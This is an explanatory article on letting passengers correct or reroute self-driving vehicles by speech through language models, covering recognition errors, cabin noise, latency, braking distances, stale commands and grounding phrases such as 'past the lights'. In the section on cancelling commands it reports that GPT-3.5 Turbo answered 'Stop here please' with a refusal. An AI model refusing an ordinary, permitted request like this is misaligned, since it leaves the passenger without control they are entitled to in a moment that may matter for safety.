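# Correcting self-driving vehicles by speech: can language models safely reroute a vehicle on spoken instructions?

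## What correcting a self-driving vehicle by speech involves

In a self-driving vehicle, software called the *driving system* does some or all of the driving. It perceives the road through cameras and other sensors, plans a path, and controls the steering, throttle and brakes. The people inside sometimes want to change what the vehicle is doing during the drive, for example to take a different street, stop earlier or leave a longer gap to the lorry in front. Until recently, they had to use a button, a map on a screen or the steering wheel. Now they can also use *large language models* (LLMs), which learn to interpret and produce language from huge amounts of text, and often from images and sound as well. LLMs can turn an ordinary sentence into something a vehicle can act on. An *instruction* is anything a person says to make a vehicle act. A *correction* is an instruction that is given while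 the vehicle is carrying out a task and changes how it continues.

Take a driverless taxi near the end of a trip. It has signalled and begun to slow towards the kerb, just short of a junction with traffic lights. The passenger looks up from a phone, sees that the restaurant is on the far side, and says: "Not here, drop me past the lights." A human driver would grunt and keep going. For the car to do the same, quite a lot has to go right:

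1. The microphone has to pick up the sentence over the road noise, and the software has to tell that the passenger is talking to the car and not into the phone.
2. The software has to recover the words. If it loses the "not", the request turns into its opposite.
3. It has to work out what the passenger means. "Here" is the stretch of kerb ahead. "Past the lights" could be ten metres beyond them or a hundred.
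4. It has to connect "the lights" with one particular set of signals in the camera image or on the map. This linking of words to the objects, places and movements they refer to is *grounding*.
5. It has to put the request into a form the driving system can use, such as a new stopping point.
6. Something has to check that the new stop is legal and safe. The far side of the junction may be a bus stop.
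7. The driving system has to abandon the pull-over, rejoin the traffic, cross the junction on green and find a space at the kerb.
8. The passenger has to learn what the car is about to do, in time to object.

*Latency* is the delay between the end of the spoken sentence and the resulting command or movement. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLM4AD*, a review from Purdue University and Toyota, that LLMs typically need seconds to process text. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second, so a correct answer can easily arrive after the car has passed the kerb.

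For each item on the list, we can ask whether the software understood, whether the car did what the passenger asked, and whether doing it was safe. The answers can easily differ. The software might understand a request to stop past the lights but refuse because of the bus stop, which is a good result. It might understand nothing, and the car might still stop past the lights because a parked van blocked the first kerb. Or the software might understand and comply, but stop the car unsafely across a cycle lane.

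*Instructions Before Actions* (Martinez-Sanchez and Greer, 2026) recorded a passenger directing a driver while Google Maps ran with its sound off, then compared the two on the 87 manoeuvres that both had announced. The passenger used words like "here" or "now" in 43.7% of cases, and Google Maps in 1.1%. The app named the road 93.1% of the time, while the passenger almost never did and never gave a distance. This was one passenger in one city, so the exact figures won't apply to everybody, but most people who have given a driver directions will recognise the habit.

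Grounding such phrases is harder than it sounds. *Towards Understanding End-of-trip Instructions in a Taxi Ride Scenario* (2018) describes the stopping place by its distance *r* and direction *θ* from an object the speaker names. In "drop me off in front of the cop car", the software must first find the police car and then work out the offset. In "past the lights", the lights are the object and *θ* points up the road. The software has to infer *r* because the passenger doesn't state it.

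### Who can take the wheel

How much a mistake matters depends on who else can stop it. The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts driving automation into six levels:

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving | Drives |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
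| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises |
| 3 | Does all the driving, under set conditions | Stays ready to take over on request |
| 4 | Does all the driving and handles its own failures, under set conditions | Rides as a passenger |
| 5 | The same, wherever a typical driver could manage | Rides as a passenger |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. The person in the driver's seat is still driving, and the system must return control as soon as that person wants it. In a *takeover*, a human driver takes control from the driving system. For example, someone who says "change lane" and then sees the car drifting towards a motorcycle can take over by turning the wheel.

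A driverless taxi is a Level 4 vehicle, and its rider is a passenger, which SAE International defines as someone with "no role in the operation of that vehicle". Even if a Level 4 car has a steering wheel and lets the rider use it, the system may delay the handover, for example in the middle of a tight curve or until the car has left a closely spaced convoy. A vehicle with no driver controls may have an emergency stop lever for riders, which makes the car look for a safe place to stop or simply halt in its path. A supervising driver who is paying attention therefore has one more chance to catch a misheard instruction, whereas a taxi rider can do little more than ask the car to stop.

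SAE International also divides the work of driving into strategic, tactical and operational effort. Strategic effort covers whether, when and where to go, and by which roads. *Rerouting* a vehicle, which means changing its destination, its stops or the roads it takes, is therefore strategic. Tactical effort covers *manoeuvres*, which are short driving actions such as a turn, a lane change or pulling over. Operational effort covers small, split-second adjustments to steering and braking. Speech generally suits strategic decisions and, with enough warning, tactical ones, but it is too slow for operational adjustments.

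### Correcting a vehicle without a conversation

Riders and drivers can already correct a vehicle without speaking. In a driverless taxi, riders mainly use the phone. Waymo, for instance, lets them choose another drop-off point or adjust it on a map, and Waymo's *In-car features* describes a "Pull over" option that sends the car to find a safe spot. In some cars with driver assistance, the driver can tap the indicator stalk to request a lane change, which the system makes when it finds a gap. The driver can also take over.

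Each of these controls has only one meaning, which is an advantage over speech, but they are also rather imprecise. Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, interviewed 18 people who had used driverless taxis in China and took 22 rides themselves. One rider had picked a drop-off point in the app without being able to see that guardrails lined the road there for 200 metres, and had to walk along the carriageway with cars going past. The rider complained that you can't ask the car, "Could you go a bit further forward?" Others wanted to stop for a bottle of water or take another route. The operator Pony.ai lets riders drag the car's stopping position forwards or backwards on a screen at pick-up, but the researchers had little idea how far a drag would move the car.

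A stop button is also little use to someone who can't find it. On one ride, the car went so slowly that the researcher panicked and looked for an emergency control, but none was in plain view. The researcher eventually noticed a phone icon on the screen and reached customer service, and a remote safety driver stopped the car.

*The Effect of Robo-taxi User Experience on User Acceptance* (2020) describes a field test in which a rider wanted to get out near the destination but had no way to tell the car.

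Speech can close some of this gap. The rider at the guardrails could have said what was wrong without knowing which menu to open. Speech also leaves the hands and eyes free, and it can combine a condition, a speed and a cabin setting in one request that no car has a button for. In *VehicleArena* (2026), a simulated city for testing driving software, one passenger asks the car to slow to about 20 km/h once it is within about 130 metres of the destination, and to turn the music off. Passengers can also say what they want without naming an action. Cui and colleagues give the example "I do not want my friends to wait for me", from which an LLM can infer that the passenger is in a hurry.

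Spoken instructions can be ambiguous. A passenger who says "I'm in a hurry" doesn't specify how much faster the car should go or whether it should overtake. Carmakers and taxi operators have reason to be careful about what they let passengers control by speech. In August 2026 the Gemini assistant in Waymo's newest cars could request a pull-over but had no control over movement or routing, according to Android Authority's *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration* (2026).

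### Five kinds of request

What a sentence can safely do depends on what it is trying to change. A group at the Technical University of Munich has proposed the most useful sorting so far. Seegert, Moller and Betz (2026), in *Modular Autonomy with Conversational Interaction*, built a system that connects an LLM to the open-source driving software Autoware, and to define its scope they divided passengers' requests into five categories:

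| Category | What the request does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Asks about the vehicle or the trip | "When do we arrive at the destination?" |
| Mission control | Sets a goal, or starts and stops the drive | "Set destination to Campus Building." |
| Configuration | Changes a lasting preference | "Keep more distance to the car in front." |
| Cooperation | Asks for a manoeuvre, which the car makes if its own checks allow | "Turn right when it's possible." |
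| Intervention | Corrects an error in what the car perceives or plans | "The traffic light is green." |

*Natural Language Interactions in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes an earlier scheme, based on passengers playing a scavenger hunt, with four groups: destination and route, driving behaviour and speed, finishing the trip, and everything else. "Drop me past the lights" belongs under finishing the trip. In the Munich scheme it is partly mission control, since it moves the stopping point, and partly cooperation, since the car has to break off a manoeuvre. The Munich scheme also adds intervention, where most of the danger lies.

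Misinterpreting "set destination to Campus Building" is less dangerous than misinterpreting "the traffic light is green". If the software gets the destination wrong, the car drives to the wrong building, but it still stops at red lights and keeps its distance, and the passenger probably has minutes to notice that the map looks odd.

The second sentence overrides the car's perception. The car is standing still because its perception software reports a red light, and the passenger's instruction replaces that report. If the passenger is right, the car avoids a needless wait. But the passenger may be looking at the signal for the next lane, or may be joking or drunk. In that case the car drives into crossing traffic, and there may be only a second or two to intervene. The perception software would normally catch the mistake, but the instruction has overruled it. In the Munich group's own simulation,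 a spoken sentence did override a red light.

Still, cars do make mistakes that a person can sometimes spot at a glance. One rider interviewed by Deng and He was in a taxi that put on its hazard lights and stopped in the middle of the road because of some kind of bag, apparently puffed up by the wind. SAE International uses almost the same case to illustrate *remote assistance*, in which staff outside the vehicle respond to its queries or suggest a path without steering it directly. In SAE's example, the assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. A passenger could supply the same information sooner, though whether the car should accept it from a passenger is a separate question.

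An instruction's category alone doesn't determine its risk, either. "Emergency, stop now" is also an intervention in the Munich scheme, and obeying it by mistake is usually much less dangerous than running a red light, though a stationary car in a fast lane is dangerous too. Among configuration instructions, asking for a shorter gap to the car in front is riskier than asking for a longer one. Even a destination can be a bad place to get out, as the rider at the guardrails found. It helps to ask whether an instruction leaves the car's own protections working or removes one.

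### Two designs

Engineers have two main ways of getting from the sentence to the wheels.

The first approach keeps the language model and the driving system separate. The model receives the instruction as text or audio, usually with some facts about the car's situation, and produces a command. The driving system then carries out the command using its own perception and planning. A *validation layer* can sit between them, using ordinary software to pass only permitted commands within set bounds.

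*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a very limited form of spoken correction. The LLM reduces every request to one of three options (drive faster, drive more carefully, or stop), asks the passenger to confirm it, and sends the choice to a separate controller as 0, 1 or 2. This design would make it hard for an unexpected, dangerous command to reach the controller. It would also make it just as hard for a passenger to get dropped off past the lights, because the closest command is "stop", which is what the passenger is objecting to.

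Cui and colleagues' approach is towards the other end of the range. They describe the LLM as the "brain" and the control module as the "hands". The LLM writes short programs for the car to execute, including numbers such as a target speed. This lets it express far more, but there is also far more to check.

The second design uses a single *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes as combining visual perception, language understanding and control in one policy, or learned rule for what to do next. The model takes in camera images and words and outputs movement, often as a path for the next few seconds. The appeal for the taxi passenger is that the same model processes both the words "past the lights" and the camera images of the lights, and nobody had to write a command for that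 case in advance.

But there may be no intermediate command for a validation layer to inspect. Other software can still check the proposed path for collisions, though that check won't show whether the path is the one the passenger asked for.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

A VLA can also look obedient without being so, and this comes down to how researchers test it. In an *open-loop test* they feed the model a recording of a real drive and compare its predicted path with the one the human driver took. Such tests are cheap and use real roads. The trouble is that a driver who is about to turn left has usually slowed down already, so the recording gives the answer away. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer found that one model, Alpamayo 2 Super, correctly predicted 90% of left turns and 88% of right turns on drives directed by a passenger. When they removed the passenger's instruction, its average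 error over the next three seconds changed by about one centimetre, which was within the statistical noise. (That average includes plenty of driving where no turn was yet in range, so it could hide some real use of the words.)

A stricter test is to pause the recording just before a junction and request a different legal turn from the one the driver made. If the predicted path changes to match, the instruction is affecting the prediction. The test is still open-loop, because the car in the recording keeps approaching the junction as its human driver intended, whatever path is predicted.

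In a *closed-loop test*, the model drives a simulated or real vehicle, and each decision changes the situation it faces next. If it brakes late for the new stopping point, it arrives too fast and has to deal with the extra speed. This kind of test can show whether a car that set off for the far side of the lights got there, and how close it came to the cyclist on the way.

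## Hearing the instruction correctly and in time

To follow an instruction such as "Not here, drop me past the lights", a car has to recognize the words correctly while the lights are still ahead. Recognizing speech accurately and in time is harder in a moving car than at a desk.

### From sound to words

Most systems turn speech into text before passing it to the LLM. The microphone produces a stream of numbers, often 16,000 a second. Software cuts the stream into overlapping slices a few hundredths of a second long and measures the energy at different pitches in each slice. A neural network trained on recordings and their transcripts then turns these measurements into the most likely words. Several research systems use Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI.

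The alternative is to give the sound directly to a language model that accepts audio. Seegert and colleagues do this in their Munich system, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite receives the recording and returns a structured command. Such a model can use the speaker's tone of voice, which a transcript omits, but there may be no transcript to check after the car does something odd.

It isn't clear yet which approach is better. *Audio2Tool* (Pahwa, Beedu and colleagues, 2026) compared them on about 30,000 spoken requests, most of them for functions in a car. The voices were synthetic, with engine, road and wind noise mixed in. On short commands such as "Open the trunk", the best audio model chose the right function 92.4% of the time, against 87.9% for the best combination of Whisper and a text model. On requests where the speaker changes their mind halfway through, the audio model was still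 slightly ahead at choosing the function (81.5% against 77.1%), but it did much worse when every setting also had to be right (24.8% against 44.1%).

In the same tests, transcription errors made one mid-sized text model less accurate. On requests where the speaker changed their mind, it chose the right function 75.2% of the time with a perfect transcript and 61.8% of the time with Whisper's.

The usual measure of a speech recogniser is its *word error rate*. Someone writes down what the speaker really said, and the software counts the words that the recogniser substituted (*S*), deleted (*D*) or inserted (*I*). If the correct transcript has *N* words, then

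WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Word error rate counts every wrong word equally, whether or not the mistake is dangerous. Suppose a passenger says "Don't turn right here" and the recogniser returns "turn right here". It has missed one word out of four, so the error rate is 25%, and the car now has the opposite instruction. "Don't turn right hear" has the same error rate but would probably do no harm. Losing "don't" from "Please don't turn right at the next junction" also reverses the instruction, but the rate is only 12.5% because the sentence is longer. A low average error rate is a good sign, but a system that has one can still reverse an instruction.

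### Words that nobody said

A speech recogniser can also output words that nobody said, and the rest of the system may act on them. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, at the University of York with Jaguar Land Rover. They used Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which Whisper transcribes the speech and an LLM picks one of a fixed set of driving scripts. A researcher spoke 30 commands into a laptop microphone and repeated them for each of four LLMs.

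The average word error rate ranged from 9% to 17% across the four runs, although the commands and the recogniser were the same each time. The recogniser once transcribed "I want to leave easily after the event" in Welsh, making nine errors for eight words, a rate of 112.5%. It reduced "Wait until the opposite vehicle passes" to "you". It also dropped the first word of "You drive too aggressively", which turns a complaint into something close to an order.

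In these three cases the LLM still picked the expected script, perhaps because each driving scenario offered only a few. It did worse with "Slow down and move to the right lane". In one run Whisper returned nothing for that sentence, and the LLM selected a lane change to the left.

Ordinary software could catch some of these errors. It can easily reject an empty transcript or one in a language the passenger doesn't speak, and the car can then ask the passenger to repeat the request. The missing "you" is harder to catch because the remaining words are still good English.

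### Road noise and other voices

In *Effects of automotive microphone frequency response characteristics and noise conditions on speech*, Buccoli, Du and colleagues (2025) mixed English sentences with noise recorded in three cars at a standstill, at 60 km/h and at 120 km/h. They then simulated 113 microphone designs and ran the results through the smallest version of Whisper. Louder driving noise clearly raised the word error rate, while the microphone's frequency response made no measurable difference. The researchers warn that Whisper may have been trained on these sentences, which could hide an effect. Carmakers who want fewer errors should probably work on the noise before buying better microphones.

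Real recordings show a similar rise in errors. Han, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CabinSep*, tested software that separates the voices in an electric car, and measured the errors that speech recognisers made on its output. The recordings are in Mandarin, so they counted wrong characters instead of wrong words. The error rate rose from 10.5% when the car was parked to 13.3% when it was moving with one recogniser, and from 15.7% to 21.5% with another.

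Other people's voices can cause more recognition errors than road noise. Before speech separation, the error rate in that test was 39% for the parked recordings and 21% for those made while driving. This is probably because more people were talking over each other in the parked recordings, though the paper doesn't break the figures down by overlapping speech.

The recordings in *AISHELL-5* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) come closest to a full family car. Two to four people chatted freely in Mandarin at speeds of up to 120 km/h, with the windows, air conditioning and stereo at different settings. Given the times at which each person spoke, the best ready-made recogniser got 20.2% of characters wrong, and a small version of Whisper got 50.7% wrong. When the software had to work out who was speaking and when, the best recogniser's error rate rose to 48.7%. Retraining it on speech from the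 same car lowered this only to 47.2%.

Free conversation is harder to transcribe than a short request, so transcription should be much more accurate than this for a lone taxi passenger, but it might not be for a parent trying to redirect the car while two children argue in the back.

Accents and children's voices are a gap in the evidence. Dai and colleagues recruited speakers without notable accents. Pahwa and colleagues chose synthetic voices with a range of accents but didn't publish separate scores for each accent. None of these studies reports results for children. A system that does well in them could still regularly mishear a particular passenger, who would have no way of knowing in advance.

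### Who spoke, and to whom

A car can work out which seat a voice came from by using several microphones, typically one for each seat. A voice reaches the nearest microphone first and loudest. Software compares the timing and strength of the sound across the microphones and produces a separate channel for each seat, with the other voices turned down.

In *LSZone*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested speech separation in a simulated cabin with six seats. Without separation, the recogniser found words in the channel of a seat where nobody was speaking 91% of the time, so a remark from the back row could easily be mistaken for an instruction from the front. Separation reduced this to 10%. Transcription still got worse as more people spoke, with 8.4% of characters wrong for one speaker, 13.6% for two and 22.4% for three.

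People also lean over, turn round and slump. Han and colleagues trained the software on a simulation of how sound travels around the cabin. In a real car, it identified a leaning passenger's seat correctly only 60% of the time. Retraining it partly on measurements from that car raised the figure to 95%.

Knowing which seat the speaker is in helps the car decide whose instructions to accept. A car with driver assistance, for example, might take lane-change requests only from the driver's seat. But the seat doesn't show whether the person was talking to the car. If a taxi relied on the seat alone, it could act on a passenger's "No, turn left" even when the passenger was talking on the phone.

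The common solution is a *wake word*, a phrase that the software listens for all the time and that opens the microphone to instructions. *Talk to Me, Jarvis* (Henel, Werner and colleagues, 2026), also from the Technical University of Munich, describes a voice assistant for driverless racing cars that uses one. An engineer at a trackside base station says "Hey Jarvis!", the assistant answers "Hi!", and the engineer gives the command. Whisper transcribes it, and a language model sorts it into one of 17 classes, including one for speech that isn't a valid command. The assistant then asks the engineer to confirm, and only a confirmed command goes on to further safety checks and to the car.

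This gives the system several chances to discard a stray remark, but each one takes time. If the wake word and greeting together take a second and a half, a car at 50 km/h travels another 21 metres in that time. A passenger who has just seen the car pass the restaurant may also forget to say "Hey Jarvis" first.

Even a wake word doesn't help much if somebody else speaks straight after it. Pahwa and colleagues tested systems on recordings in which the main speaker makes one request ("Navigate home") and a second voice, standing in for a radio, a podcast or another person, makes another ("Set temperature to 72"). The best system chose the right function in 50.5% of cases, and got the function and all its settings right in 15.7%. The systems were open models tested on synthetic speech without retraining for the task, so a carmaker's own system may well do better. But on this evidence, a car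 carrying several people should confirm any instruction that would be risky to carry out by mistake.

### How long the software takes

Published latencies are difficult to compare because they cover different parts of the process. In 2024, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control*, found that a small model running in a Lexus was about three times faster than GPT-4o in the cloud. The cloud has since caught up, at least with small, quick models:

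| System | Where the model ran | Average time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, small model | In the car | 1.6–2.0 s | Language model only |
| Cui and colleagues, GPT-4o | Cloud | 4.8–5.8 s | Language model only |
| Henel and colleagues, Mistral 7B | Laptop | 1.39 s | Text to command |
| Henel and colleagues, five OpenAI models | Cloud | 3.4–21.1 s | Text to command |
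| Seegert and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Cloud | 1.72 s | Recorded speech to command |
| Feakins and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Cloud | 1.83 s | Speech recognition and language model |
| Feakins and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | Cloud | 3.09 s | Speech recognition and language model |
| Feakins and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | Cloud | 3.65 s | Speech recognition and language model |

The fastest time in the table, 1.39 seconds for the racing assistant, is also one of the least complete. It starts when the text is ready, so it leaves out the wake word, transcription and confirmation. Transcription alone took between 1.2 and 1.6 seconds on average in the York tests. The 1.72 seconds in Munich includes understanding the speech, and the system was right about 97% of the time, but the timing comes from synthetic recordings without road noise.

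On-board models keep working in a tunnel, but they have to be small, and a small model usually needs extra training. The racing assistant's model classified 27% of commands correctly before Henel and colleagues trained it on their own examples, and 97.6% afterwards. They did not train the cloud models this way and tested them on a smaller set of commands, so it would be unfair to conclude that the small model is better.

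Average response times also hide the longest delays, which matter because a passenger needs the car to respond to each instruction in time. Claude Opus 4.5's longest response in York took 5.2 seconds from speech to script. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which reasons before it answers, averaged 17.5 seconds for the language model alone, and one response took 105 seconds in total. Feakins and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are entirely unsuitable for this job. That may be too sweeping, since these models date from 2025 and developers can often limit how long a model reasons. Still, a car needs a guaranteed maximum response time, which cloud services rarely offer. A cloud service may also fail to respond at all, and one of the Munich system's 30 simulated drives failed because of a server error.

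Latencies measured in a laboratory also tend to be too low. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, timed several driving models in the lab and on a real car with the same type of graphics processor. One of them, Alpamayo-1.5, took 0.96 seconds per plan in the lab, 1.34 seconds in the car, and 4.53 seconds in the car with its usual software and display tools running. These models plan from camera images and don't process speech, but an on-board language model would also have to share the car's computer with other software.

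### How early the passenger has to speak

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and the passenger says "Turn right here". The sentence takes about 1.5 seconds, during which the car covers 21 metres. If translating it into a command takes 1.7 seconds, as in the Munich system, the car covers another 24 metres. Then it has to slow to about 15 km/h for the corner. At a deceleration *a* of 3 m/s², the distance it needs is

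*d* = (*v*₁² − *v*₂²) / 2*a* = (13.9² − 4.2²) / 6 ≈ 29 metres

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the speeds before and after braking. Altogether, the passenger must start speaking about 74 metres before the turn. At 80 km/h, or 22.2 metres per second, the distance roughly doubles:

| | 50 km/h | 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Saying "Turn right here" (1.5 s) | 21 m | 33 m |
| Translating it (1.7 s) | 24 m | 38 m |
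| Slowing to 15 km/h at 3 m/s² | 29 m | 79 m |
| Total | 74 m | about 150 m |

Most of the increase comes from the braking, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

These figures are optimistic. They assume fairly firm braking at 3 m/s², and at a gentler 2 m/s² the total at 50 km/h rises to 88 metres. They also leave out the time the software needs to notice that the passenger has stopped talking, plan the turn, and check for a cyclist on the inside. Every extra second adds 14 metres at 50 km/h and 22 metres at 80 km/h. With the 5.2-second response from the York tests, the passenger would have to speak about 123 metres before the turn. With the 105-second response, the distance would be about a kilometre and a half.

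Someone who says "here" often means a turning much closer than 74 metres. In town, a car that obeys this instruction only when it is safe will therefore often have to reply that it's too late. Passengers would do better to say "take the next right after the church" early. The car could save a little time by starting to process an instruction before the passenger finishes speaking, but it might then act on the first half of "Turn right... no, sorry, left".

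### When an instruction goes stale

An instruction is *stale* if it made sense when the passenger said it but no longer does when the command is ready. In the example at 50 km/h, the car travels 44 metres in that time. If the software then looks for the nearest right turn, it may find the wrong one. To avoid this, it can store the time of each utterance and interpret "here" relative to where the car was when the passenger spoke.

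It can also give each command an expiry condition, after which the car drops the command and tells the passenger. For a turn, a distance works better than a number of seconds. At 50 km/h, with the same braking as before, "turn right here" should expire 29 metres before the junction. A fixed limit of five seconds would let the car go past that point in free-flowing traffic, and would cancel a valid instruction in a queue. "Overtake that lorry" expires when the lorry turns off, while "keep a longer gap" can last for the whole trip.

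There is little published evidence on how well an expiry time for spoken commands would work. Neither Henel and colleagues nor Seegert and colleagues describe one. The closest evidence comes from driving models, whose plans also go out of date while the car is moving.

In a field experiment, Huang and colleagues let a model called DriveVA drive a full-size test car at up to 5.4 km/h, with a safety driver ready to take over. Nobody in the car gave it spoken instructions. The model produced a new plan from camera images about every 1.5 seconds, and at any moment the picture behind the plan in use was typically 2.3 seconds old. The researchers compared two ways of using these ageing plans:

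- With *plan tracking*, the controller compared the planned path with the car's current position every hundredth of a second and corrected the steering.
- With *command hold*, it worked out one speed and one steering curve from each plan, and kept them until the next plan arrived.

The safety driver took over three times under plan tracking and four times under command hold. A rater who didn't know which controller was running attributed four of the seven takeovers to errors in the plan, two to outside causes and one to a stale command. In the stale-command case, which happened under command hold, the driver braked at about 5.7 km/h, when the image used for the plan was 2.45 seconds old.

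One takeover, judged by one person, is very weak evidence, but it agrees with the same researchers' simulations. In those simulations, one model collided on 80 to 90% of routes when its plans regularly missed a half-second deadline and the car repeated its last command while it waited. When the researchers instead froze the camera image for up to three seconds at a time but kept giving the model the car's current speed and position, collisions stayed near their normal level.

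This suggests converting a spoken instruction into a goal tied to a place, such as "turn right at this junction", which the driving system can pursue using its own up-to-date view of the road. A direct steering command would be much more dangerous if it arrived two seconds late.

In a related test, Huang and colleagues deliberately delayed the plans of a faster model, which had completed all five trips along a 143-metre route at up to 14 km/h. With an extra half second of delay, the car drove smoothly. With an extra second, it still finished every trip, but the steering became jerky. With two extra seconds, it left its lane on both attempts. Delay matters less for a spoken request, as long as a separate driving system keeps the car in its lane while the language model works.

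### Cancelling, and when to finish

A passenger may change their mind and give a second command while the car is still processing or carrying out the first. The simplest rule is that the newer command replaces the older one. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) used this rule in a test where general-purpose AI models drove a Toyota Corolla slowly around cones in a car park. The car could keep moving while a model worked out its next command. Of the four models tested, only GPT-6 Astra finished the course, on its second attempt.

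The car must treat the instruction the passenger said later as the newer one, even if that instruction is processed first. Suppose a passenger says "turn right" and, 1.5 seconds later, "no, straight on". If the first instruction takes 4.5 seconds to process and the correction takes 2.5, the correction is ready first. A car that obeys whichever instruction was ready last would turn right.

Feedback can also come too late to be useful. The Munich system carries out the command and then uses the language model to compose a reply, which takes another 1.8 seconds on average. In the example at 50 km/h, a passenger who spoke at the last possible moment would hear the reply begin about 1.4 seconds before the corner. Translating "No, straight on" would take longer than that, so the cancellation would arrive after the car had started to turn.

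To save time, the screen can show the planned turn as soon as the command is ready, and the car can play recorded replies for common responses, as Henel and colleagues do. A few words, such as "stop" and "cancel", could also bypass the language model and go to a small on-board detector like those that listen for a wake word. This would also keep the model from refusing such commands, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did in the York tests when it answered "Stop here please" with "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request." The detector will sometimes react to a "stop" meant for somebody else, so the car should probably respond by abandoning the new manoeuvre or slowing down gently, and brake hard only in emergencies.

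Sometimes the car shouldn't cancel a manoeuvre. If it is turning across oncoming traffic and its front half is already in the other lane, stopping there is more dangerous than completing the turn. Each manoeuvre therefore needs a point after which the car finishes it before acting on a new request. For this turn, that point comes just before the car enters the oncoming lane. The point is harder to set for a lane change, because a car halfway over the line may be able to go back, or a motorcycle may have moved into the space it left. The driving system can detect the motorcycle, so it should decide whether to go back, and the passenger may have to wait a few seconds before the car acts on the request.

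## Working out what the speaker means, and when to ask

"Drop me behind the grey car" is ambiguous if there are three grey cars along the kerb, even if the car has recognised every word correctly. People leave out details they expect the listener to work out, and they are used to human listeners.

### What a correct transcript leaves open

| What is unclear | Example | What the car still has to find out |
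|---|---|---|
| Which object | "Stop behind the grey car" | Which of the grey cars |
| Which place | "Pull in here" | The kerb beside the car, or the gap just ahead |
| Whose left | "Park to the left of the bus" | The passenger's left, or the bus's own left |
| How much | "Slow down a bit" | 5 km/h or 20 |
| For how long | "Stay in the right-hand lane" | Until the next junction, or for the whole trip |
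| Which action | "I'm in a hurry" | More speed, another route, or a closer drop-off |

A car may have to work out several things from one request. *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning* (Martinez-Sanchez, Roy and Greer, 2026) gives the example of a passenger who wants to get out past a junction, "behind the gray car, in the open curb space". The car has to find the grey car, recognise when it has passed the junction, and check that stopping there is legal. But about 64% of the passenger-style instructions in the paper's data refer to no object at all. Researchers have worked most on finding objects, which, by that figure, would help with only about a third of instructions.

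Words like "here" are difficult because the speaker often expresses part of the meaning without words. *MM-Conv* (2026), a collection of 4,211 references to objects from natural conversations, starts from the observation that people convey meaning through speech, gestures and gaze together, and that current models often fail to combine these. A car that has only the transcript of "over there" cannot tell that the passenger is pointing at a gap. *Vision and Language* (2026) raises another concern, that passengers may influence the driving unintentionally if a small change in wording can alter the car's path.

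Passengers also get left and right wrong. In *Talk2Car*, a collection of written commands for a self-driving car (Deruyttere, Vandenhende and colleagues, 2019), one command begins "There's my mum, on the right!", but the woman is on the left. The writer adds that she is the one walking closest to the car, so software that weighs the whole command can still find her.

Even when the general meaning of a request is clear, how much to change the driving is a matter of judgement. In *Jev with Foresight*, Qu, Chen and Labi (2026) tested language-guided driving in a simulation of cars merging onto a motorway. When the request was "I'm late for a meeting, please get me there quickly," a fast decision model called Jev raised the average speed from 69 to 96 km/h. GPT-6-luna raised it from 69 to 82 km/h, although both models worked from the same interpretation of the sentence.

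After another request, "Please drive gently, I get carsick easily," the average speed fell to 43 km/h. The system rates each request on a single scale from "stop" to "as fast as possible", so it can do little but treat "gently" as "slowly". A passenger who gets carsick may well prefer smoother braking and cornering to driving very slowly on a motorway.

In the same system, an instruction about driving style applies until the passenger says something else, while a lane change instruction applies until the model estimates at least a 50% chance that the change is complete. Each new utterance replaces the last, so a passenger who asks for gentle driving and later says "move left" could lose the gentle driving, which few people would expect.

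Indirect requests don't state the action. *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that has to work out that "I'm thirsty" calls for a cup or a drink. In a car, the same words might be a request to stop at a shop or only a remark.

In *Human-Centric Autonomous Systems With LLMs for User Command Reasoning*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested LLMs on 1,099 passenger commands. For each command, the model answered eight yes-or-no questions about what it involved, such as whether the car needed to sense its surroundings and whether it might break a traffic law. GPT-4 answered 89% of the questions correctly, but got all eight right for only 38% of commands. That is close to the 39% expected if its mistakes were independent (0.89⁸ ≈ 0.39).

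Some of the mistakes were disagreements over definitions. GPT-4 gave 276 wrong answers about whether a command required monitoring of the cabin, mostly because the researchers had listed things like multimedia under that heading in their prompt. Newer models would probably score higher, but a request that depends on eight separate judgements will come out right only 92% of the time even if each judgement is right 99% of the time.

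### How software links a phrase to an object

For "stop behind the grey car", a typical system works like this:

1. An object detector draws boxes around the cars, people and other things in the camera image.
2. A neural network turns the contents of each box into a *vector*, a list of numbers that describes what is there. Another network turns the command into a vector of the same length.
3. The software compares each box with the command. The simplest way is to multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results: score = *r*₁*c*₁ + *r*₂*c*₂ + … + *r*ₙ*c*ₙ. Training has pushed this score up for matching pairs, so the box with the highest score wins.
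4. The position of the box in the image gives the object's direction, and a laser scanner or an estimate from the image gives its distance. The car knows its own position, so it can place the object on its map.
5. The software uses the map and the sensors to find a legal, empty space behind the object.

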